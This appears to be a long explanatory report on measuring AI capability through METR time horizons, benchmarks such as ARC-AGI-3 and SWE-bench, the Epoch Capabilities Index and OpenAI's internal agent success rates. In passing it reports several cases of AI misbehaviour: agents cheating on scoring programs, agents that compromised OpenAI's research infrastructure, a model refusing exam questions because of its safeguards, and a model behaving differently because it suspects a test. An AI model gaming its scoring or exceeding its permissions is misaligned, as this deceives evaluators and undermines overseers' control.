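Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, although it seems the natural choice for anyone who wants the work done properly. An agent that took a shortcut might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Fixing the scoring program and running the task again would show whether it could, but this would take more staff time for each new trick.

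Legitimate successes on a few tasks can also change a horizon substantially. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and when it left those out, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. The difference came mainly from RE-Bench, which supplies only five of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one of them, training a small chatbot, which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed.

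A model that had seen the answers in training would produce the same pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in its own simple checks. METR thinks Claude Opus 4.6 is simply very good at this kind of task, in which the agent has to make something run faster or score higher.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Real work is rarely as tidy as METR's tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, notes that the tasks usually need much less context than an average task in the middle of a larger project. Witkin emphasizes differences that METR itself listed. For example, none of the tasks involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

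METR tried to measure the effect by rating its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a mistake is irreversible and whether it is hard to tell if the work has succeeded. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. The similar rate of improvement is METR's best answer to Witkin, but it was measured over a limited range of messiness, because software had to be able to score even the messiest tasks.

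Results also depend on how the work is scored. When METR later judged agents' output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores, the agents' performance dropped substantially. METR also examined agents' solutions to SWE-bench, a test made of real problems from public software projects. Maintainers of such projects would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Some changes broke the project's conventions or damaged unrelated code, and others didn't fix the problem.

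Human contributors often have to revise their work before a maintainer accepts it, and the agents might have revised theirs successfully if they had received the same comments. Still, a stricter standard can greatly shorten a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, even an agent that passed every test would succeed only 50% of the time, and a weaker one would have no 50% horizon. The rejection rate probably varies with task length, so halving the published horizons would not correct them.

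The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues moved further from automatic scoring by including tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models did poorly at the kind of work an automated researcher would have to do, though two tasks measured once can't show how fast models are improving at it.

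METR can't easily solve the problem by making its automatic tests more realistic. Developers can train a model on any task that software can score, so models get much more practice at that kind of task than at others. To avoid overestimating ability at real work, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those AI companies use for training. Figures from OpenAI's own work suggest a large gap between test results and ability at real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, which would put their horizon on that work at roughly three hours.

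### The level and the growth rate

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizon measured for any one model. Slow contractors, a strict or lenient scoring rule and a poorly chosen curve can each change a model's horizon severalfold, but they change the doubling time only if their effect differs between older and newer models. The long-run growth rate is also more certain than the recent acceleration, which depends on long tasks, most of which lack measured human times. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has warned that a consistent error in the estimated human times for those tasks could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

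Even accurate time-horizon figures for past models leave future progress uncertain. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data. The curves fitted about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but diverged widely when he extended them into the future.

Both the level and the growth rate also depend on human time being a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI, and in some kinds of work it isn't. METR found only a weak relation between human time and difficulty for models on video-understanding tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success, although better-paid jobs should generally take longer. METR has no explanation for that result. If longer jobs aren't reliably harder for a model, its time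 horizon means little, even within programming.

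## What do benchmarks and combined indices show?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models from different companies. A time horizon converts results into human working time, but most benchmark scores are the share of tasks a model gets right.

A benchmark is useful only while models get some of its tasks right and others wrong, because two models that both score 0%, or both score 99%, may still differ a great deal in ability. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to 100% that the remaining differences mean little. Designers try to delay saturation by choosing tasks that current models nearly always fail, but models have gone from failing some of these benchmarks to saturating them in as little as five months.

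Hard benchmarks quickly become easy, partly because models are improving faster and partly because companies try to score well on them. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, says that by December 2025 all four major AI companies were publishing ARC-AGI results with their new models. A developer that wants a good score can create similar tasks and train on them with RL, without seeing the test itself. A benchmark also becomes easy quickly if its tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

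| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best score at launch | Highest later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Find the rule behind grid puzzles | Single digits, March 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | 0.37%, March 2026 | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 14 months |
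| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many subjects | Under 10%, January 2025 | 65.0% with tools, Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 20 months |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | – | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – |

The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the 50 original Tier 4 problems with a set of 43. Vellum, a software company that republishes OpenAI's results on its blog, notes that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI's involvement probably isn't the main reason for GPT-6 Astra's score, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 87.8%.

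Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen while the cost per task has fallen. In December 2025 the best verified system, which the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $30 a task. Mowshowitz reports that eleven months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% at 50 cents a task.

Humanity's Last Exam has gone longest without being saturated. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reported that the best of the leading models scored 41% in December 2025. In R&D World's June table (2026), Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored 64.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 added only half a point in September, and GPT-6 Astra, which had just saturated two other benchmarks, scored 57.2%. Models may have stopped improving at this kind of question, but the answer key may also be wrong for some of the remaining questions, which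 would keep even a perfect model below 100%.

Scores also depend on how evaluators treat refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of the exam's questions because of its safeguards. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators let an older model answer the refused questions, but significantly lower when they counted refusals as failures.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

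Of these benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing learning in an unfamiliar setting. It has 135 small turn-based games, which the agent plays without instructions. The agent has to try actions to see what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. In one game, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it on first sight, not that a typical person could complete them all. About 500 members of the public took part, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles.

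The score depends on how many actions the agent needs as well as on whether it wins. The Decoder describes a formula that squares the agent's efficiency relative to a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, then:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 100%

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An agent that finished every level by inefficient trial and error could therefore have scored 1%, so the very low scores of early 2026 don't show that models failed 99% of the levels.

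Scores also depend on the choice of baseline. According to The Decoder's account of the launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, while ARC Prize's September comparison uses the median player among those who finished the level. The median is easier to match, but it still excludes everyone who gave up.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 hardly moved for the first few weeks. By 1 May, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra came out six weeks later.

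### Why GPT-6 Astra got two scores on one day

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model was the same, but the harness differed.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is a simple interface that works the same way for every company's models. The model receives everything it needs to play, but between actions it keeps only the notes it has written, not its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work.

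The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for the lower and "high" for the higher. With both harnesses on "high", Astra scored 54.8% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. The setting hardly mattered on the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, compared with 35.2% on the Standard harness. A model that isn't reasoning should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the Provider Adapter's gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

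Astra was also faster with the Provider Adapter, which let it keep its work. Across the runs in which Astra solved the same game at the same setting with both harnesses, it took less than a third of the time with the Provider Adapter and used about half as many tokens.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, puts the result down to the software. The earlier results suggest that the model mattered at least as much. In the summer, OpenAI had run GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, and The Decoder reports that its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. Here are the scores of four models under both conditions:

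| Model | Standard harness | Company's own context features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra added 55 points on the Standard harness and about 62 with OpenAI's features. Changing the harness added 31 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself, so that figure is less certain than the others. Still, no harness that ARC Prize or OpenAI tried brought GPT-5.6 Sol close to a perfect score.

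The harness can also change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points on the Standard harness and trails it by about two on the other. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technology around it. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The higher score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what a product can do, since customers can use the same context features. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

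OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying at the launch that people may look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model".

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met part of that standard within the games. With the Provider Adapter on its "max" setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. This refuted ARC Prize's prediction before the launch that people would remain more efficient than AI, even on games that AI could finish. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always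 has the same effect, advantages that a new employee learning how an office works does not have.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A high benchmark score is misleading if the model was trained on the answers. This problem, called contamination, can happen unintentionally because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people publish benchmark questions and discuss the solutions.

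ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping tasks secret. It publishes some for practice and tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set. The companies must agree not to retain the data, but the tasks still pass through their computers, which ARC Prize acknowledges is a risk. It keeps a separate private set for its public competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 15,154 entries scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, less than half of what Poetiq's system scored on the semi-private ones. The gap doesn't measure contamination, however, because the winning entry spent only 20 cents a task.

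SWE-bench Verified had no such protection, because its 500 problems come from public software projects whose repairs anyone can look up. For two years it was the best-known test of AI programming. A model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability, after finding that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

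OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them, the tests rejected correct solutions. Suppose a program should refuse a negative price, but the hidden test requires an exact error message that the description doesn't mention. A correct fix could then fail the test.

Claude Mythos 5 nevertheless scored 95.5% in June, according to R&D World. It therefore failed about 23 of the 500 problems and must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, since experienced programmers often follow the same conventions, or it may have remembered the published fixes. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the rise from about 81% in December 2025 to 95.5% is poor evidence of how much coding ability improved.

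SWE-bench Pro is a newer test of the same kind, with longer problems and more protection against contamination. Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on it and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, 15 and 19 points below their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination and harder problems may each explain part of the drop. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, which judges code by the standards of working software. Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, so its measured coding ability depends heavily on the benchmark used.

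Contamination can raise a benchmark score by letting a model pass problems it can't solve, while faulty tests can lower the score by rejecting correct solutions. If both affect the same benchmark, the errors may partly cancel in the total, but that doesn't make the total more meaningful.

### Partial credit and long sequences

Scores on OSWorld, which tests how well a model operates a computer, depend heavily on the scoring rule. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89% on version 2.1 with credit for partly completed tasks, and 55% when only complete ones counted. On version 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes a task, and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes.

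The first number shows that the model usually completes most of a task. The second matters more to someone who wants the model to work unsupervised, because an order form with one wrong field may be useless.

The difference grows when each step depends on the one before. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated company network in which an agent has to complete 32 steps. Because errors compound, small gains in reliability per step greatly raise the rate of full completion. If the steps were independent and equally risky, an agent that improved from 95% to 99% per step would finish the whole sequence in 72% of its attempts instead of 19%. The same improvement would add only four percentage points to its score on a test of 32 separate questions.

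Strict scoring also explains why some benchmarks are far from saturated. On one legal test, a model's work must meet every requirement, and a serious factual error such as an invented citation reduces the score to zero. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.2% on a version of this test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 8.6%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks saturate, so researchers can't track progress for long with a single one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, which puts models from different years on the same scale.

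It works much like the item-response models in the previous section. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The model's expected score *p* is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. Epoch AI finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that together best match all the published results.

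To see how this connects different tests, suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 120. Model A is tested on both. Model B is newer, and its developers skip the easy one.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 27% |
| B | Not tested | 73% |

1. Model A's 73% on the easy benchmark puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, so its capability is 130.
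2. Its 27% on the hard benchmark puts it 10 points below that one's difficulty, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 140.
3. Model B's 73% on the hard benchmark puts its capability at 150.

The formula now predicts that Model B would score about 95% on the easy benchmark, on which it was never tested. A third model tested on the hard benchmark and a still harder one would extend the scale again. A chain of such overlaps connects the tests of 2023 to those of 2026, although no single model has informative scores on both. But an unreliable score in one overlap would misplace every model further along the chain, for example if the model in the middle had been trained on the answers to one of its tests.

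The size of a point is arbitrary, because stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match would give the same predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 20-point gain is therefore as large as the gap between those two models, but it can't be converted into a percentage improvement in capability.

How much an index gain raises a model's benchmark score depends on the benchmark and the model's starting score. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a 15-point index gain raises the score from 50% to 82%, or from 90% to 98%. On a benchmark with half that slope, the same gain raises it from 50% to only 68%.

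The best score on the index has recently risen by 14 to 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimated about 15 points a year from April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate, and a later analysis gave 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5, which came out thirteen months earlier. That is a rise of about 16 points a year. The index's formula converts capability into odds of success, so a steady rise in points multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor each year. A linear rise on the index can therefore reflect the same progress as an exponential rise in METR's time horizons.

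Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 173.4, according to Mowshowitz, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon next at 169.8. GPT-6.2 Astra later matched Fable. Their score is 23 points above GPT-5's, a gain of nearly 19 points a year over about 15 months, which is faster than the trend. But a rate based on two models depends too much on their release dates to count as a second acceleration.

The speed-up in 2024 is better supported, because it appears across many models. In Epoch AI's other measures, the speed-up is mainly in programming and mathematics, which supply many of the benchmarks that researchers can build and score. The index may therefore have sped up more than AI as a whole.

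Using a single number also means assuming that models differ mainly in one general ability. This works fairly well when models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the rest, but it hides exceptions such as GPT-6 Astra's weak result on Humanity's Last Exam. The source of an index also matters, since Anthropic (2026) keeps an internal version separate from the public leaderboard.

### What saturation proves

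When a model saturates a benchmark without having seen the answers, it can do those tasks under those conditions. This refutes claims that the tasks were beyond current methods, which some people made about each ARC-AGI test in turn. Saturation also means that the benchmark can no longer measure progress. GPT-6 Astra's successor can't score above 100% on ARC-AGI-3 however much better it is, though its cost fell from about $18,800 to $4,100 in under three months.

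Saturation of a benchmark is weaker evidence of a general ability, even when the designers chose the tasks to represent that ability. Every, a media and software company that tries new models on its own work, found that GPT-6.2 Astra stopped too soon when building complete programs, and none of the staff who tried it switched back to it. One team's preferences prove little, and some mathematicians and scientists admired the model. Still, a test of small games with definite goals would not reveal any of the problems Every's staff complained about.

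Companies also choose which test results to publish and how to run the tests. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, and that Fable ran on its most expensive setting while Astra did not. Two of the other tests in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GDPval v2 and LifeVal, are OpenAI's own.

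A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model manages a simulated vending-machine business. Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly. It treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as suspected traps, placed small orders to avoid risk, and paid 40% more for its stock. Its low score may reflect this suspicion more than a lack of business sense, though a manager who mistook ordinary bad luck for a trap would also lose money in a real business.

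The largest gap in combined indices is the tasks that nobody turns into benchmarks. A benchmark task has to fit a reasonable time and budget, start from the same position for every model and have a result that someone can mark consistently. Settling a dispute between two departments meets none of these conditions, and neither does choosing a research question that will produce results in three years. Adding benchmarks to an index makes it a more precise measure of the work that can be tested, but doesn't extend it to these other tasks. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where the designers can't write down the right answer in advance.

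## Do test results carry over to real work?

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete tasks from its researchers without help. The researchers needed the work done and were not testing a model, so the results give an outside check on the benchmarks. Between March and October, the success rate doubled on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose even faster on longer ones.

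| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI had described its general method in September, when it first published figures of this kind. An AI agent reviews records of researchers' sessions and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any chart point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

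Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are, because outcomes are hardest to judge on open-ended tasks, where agents tend to be weaker. The AI judge may also accept a polished result that is wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

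The September figures also included tasks that agents completed with human help. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Success varies widely with the kind of work. The table combines examples from OpenAI, TechRadar and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and the rest are narrower.

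| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

The lowest figure is for programming, where agents do best on benchmarks. Code that runs finished models has to fit into a large existing system and be fast as well as correct, which may be why agents so often fail at it. They can still be valuable there, because a successful improvement keeps saving money, while a failed attempt takes only computing power and the time someone needs to reject it. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve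 this code and cut the cost of running OpenAI's models by 20%.

Because success rates differ so much between types of task, a change in the mix of tasks can raise the average even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers give agents 20 monitoring tasks and 80 tasks that involve writing code to run models. At the rates in the table, the agents succeed at about 36% of them. If the researchers later assign 50 of each, the same agents succeed at 52%.

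OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from a change in what researchers delegate, and its September report gives some support for this. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the table. But researchers also gave agents more high-level and longer tasks over the same period. If the tasks within each range of lengths also became harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI could separate the two effects by running March's requests again with October's agents, at least where it could restore the files as they were in March.

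### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares these records with what benchmarks predict. He puts the 80% horizon for OpenAI at about 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. His figure of about 9 minutes for Google comes from a similar chart that the company published when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

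To predict time horizons from benchmarks, Naam uses a rule of thumb that every five additional points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double a model's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks. He gets predictions of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the companies' internal horizons. He adds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

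A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, performance on real work lags the benchmarks by about 20 months. That lag would delay the forecasters' milestones but not rule them out, so whether the gap is widening, as Naam claims, matters more than its current size.

The rule of thumb could be wrong for the newest models, but such an error wouldn't explain most of the gap. METR measured an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model. That is still 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google.

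The choice of people to time could explain much more. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing his gaps by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or a lag of only seven or eight months. This correction is the most favourable to the benchmarks, and it applies in full only if experts are typically ten times as fast and the two companies' estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code.

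Ambiguous requests are harder to allow for. Lee points out that people at work are sometimes unsure what needs doing, change their goals along the way, and disagree about whether the finished job is any good. An agent can't reach an 80% success rate if more than a fifth of the requests are impossible to satisfy, however short they are. To see how strongly this affects the result, take the example from earlier of a model whose 50% horizon is 4 hours and whose 80% horizon is 48 minutes. If some requests of every length are impossible, its horizons shrink as follows:

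| Impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 h | 48 min |
| 5% | 3 h 32 min | 35 min |
| 10% | 3 h 5 min | 22 min |
| 15% | 2 h 39 min | 10 min |
| 20% | 2 h 13 min | None |

Naam's overall conclusions changed little when he accounted for the uncertainty in his adjustment. Still, if an analyst assumed that 10% of requests were impossible and the true share were 15%, the estimated 80% horizon would be badly wrong, while the 50% horizon would change much less. How much to adjust is also debatable. A good employee asks what an unclear request means, so an agent that guesses wrong has failed at part of the job.

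### Is the gap widening?

Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. A different standard of success gives a different picture. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates for March and October, and treating the tasks in each group as if they were all in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives these estimates:

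| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

Agents' time horizon on real work grew only a little more slowly than on METR's tasks when measured at a 50% success rate, but it hardly grew at 80%. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on METR's suite. If so, Naam is right that progress has been slow for anyone who needs reliable work, but his figures don't show that progress on OpenAI's research tasks has been slow in general.

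The 80% estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because they extend a curve fitted to tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 20 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only three minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly coincidence, since his figure includes an upward adjustment.

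June to October was an unusual period at OpenAI. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August it limited work with the new Astra model to higher-security environments. Agents with fewer permissions might complete fewer tasks, and so might researchers who had to use an older model, regardless of what the best model could do.

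Google's chart covers only one period, so the evidence for a widening gap comes from OpenAI alone. Anthropic has not released comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

Some Google employees have noticed a similar gap, though they haven't measured it. According to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which relays a Bloomberg report, they doubt that Argon can do what its test results suggest and find its programming uneven, for example when it builds websites and apps. Other employees believe Google has caught up with its rivals.

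Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software tasks. It also cites Google's announcements that Argon found changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in the company's data-centre monitoring systems, and that its agents are helping to translate programs of more than 800,000 lines into Rust. These successes are compatible with a short 80% horizon. Google chose them because they went well, and translating code into Rust is a precisely specified job, as was the Bun port, where agents also did well. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating the whole.

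METR shares some of Naam's concerns and has been studying how benchmark success translates into real-world effects. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the open-ended tasks in METR's November update and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### When an agent saves time

An agent can save time even on tasks it often fails. Suppose a person would need time *T* to do a task, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the person spends time *c* writing the request and checking the result. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task. The expected time is then:

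*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

The agent saves time on average if *c* is less than *pT*. With a 46% chance of success at a three-hour task, the person saves time on average if writing and checking take less than 83 minutes. If they take 30 minutes, the expected time falls from three hours to about two hours and seven minutes. With an 80% chance of success at a 16-minute task, writing and checking must take less than 13 minutes, and the average saving can't exceed 13 minutes either.

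So it can be worth giving an agent tasks longer than its 80% horizon. If people can recognise a failure quickly, they may save the most time on tasks where the agent fails about half the time. Otherwise, people end up using wrong results, and the formula leaves out the damage this causes.

By the same arithmetic, a capable model can slow people down. Someone who knows a program very well has a small *T*, but still has to explain the job and read the agent's code. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers' work was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), early-2025 models slowed these developers down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a one-hour horizon on METR's tasks, meaning it could complete hour-long test tasks half the time, but that ability did not yet save these experts time.

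By early 2026, METR's new data suggested that more recent models did speed developers up materially. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, partly because some developers refused to take part or kept tasks out of the study when they expected AI to help a lot. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them but not help with the rest. She doesn't want to risk doing the first five by hand, so she enters only the other five. The trial then finds no speed-up, although using AI on all ten tasks would have cut her time from 20 hours to 15.

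Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to measure the time each task takes. If two tasks run side by side and both finish after an hour, timing each one separately gives a total of two hours, although the developer finished both in one. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in its raw data, but it can't say by how much. It has been exploring other methods, such as using transcripts of agents' work to estimate the time saved.

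Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports on two surveys in which OpenAI asked its researchers how much they value agents. In one, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In the other, of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 30% of the team's computing power.

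The trades were hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells agents. Still, their answers suggest that agents are useful for more than 16-minute jobs. Unlike an engineer, agents can work on four tasks at once and start again immediately after a failure, which makes up for many of their mistakes when the researcher can check the results.

### Work outside AI companies

OpenAI and Google employ people who are unusually good at using AI, and much of their work is programming. OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark to cover a much wider range of professional work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes the first version, released in September 2025, which covers 44 mainly digital occupations in nine sectors of the economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks like those in their own jobs, such as writing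 a legal brief, making a sales forecast or preparing a police department's report on buying new rifles.

Experts compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which, and rated the model's as better, as good or worse. No automatic check is needed, because a grader can judge whether a report is useful as well as whether its figures add up. The win rate of OpenAI's models had risen from roughly 10% to 35% in about a year. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first tests, came close to matching the professionals across nearly all sectors.

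GDPval is good evidence that progress has extended beyond code and mathematics, but it covers tasks rather than whole jobs. Each task came with the necessary documents, clear requirements and formatting instructions. In ordinary work, someone has to find or settle these before the writing starts. Transformer notes that models did less well in many occupations that depend on building relationships over time, working out what a client really wants, or making judgments that go beyond the data.

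Blind comparison also does not account for how much harm a rare serious error can do. Suppose a model's reports are slightly better than a professional's 95 times in 100, but contain an invented legal requirement the other five times. The model would win 95% of the comparisons, but an employer might still refuse to use it without a lawyer checking every page.

### Revenue and adoption

Hanania, who cites Naam's chart in arguing that AI is a normal technology, says his side of the debate prefers market indicators to the opinions of people in the industry. Sales have an advantage over benchmarks because customers use AI on their own messy problems and can stop paying if it doesn't help. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, according to The Tribune. Six months after joining, individual users sent about 50% more messages or other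 requests a day than in their first month and tried twice as many different tasks.

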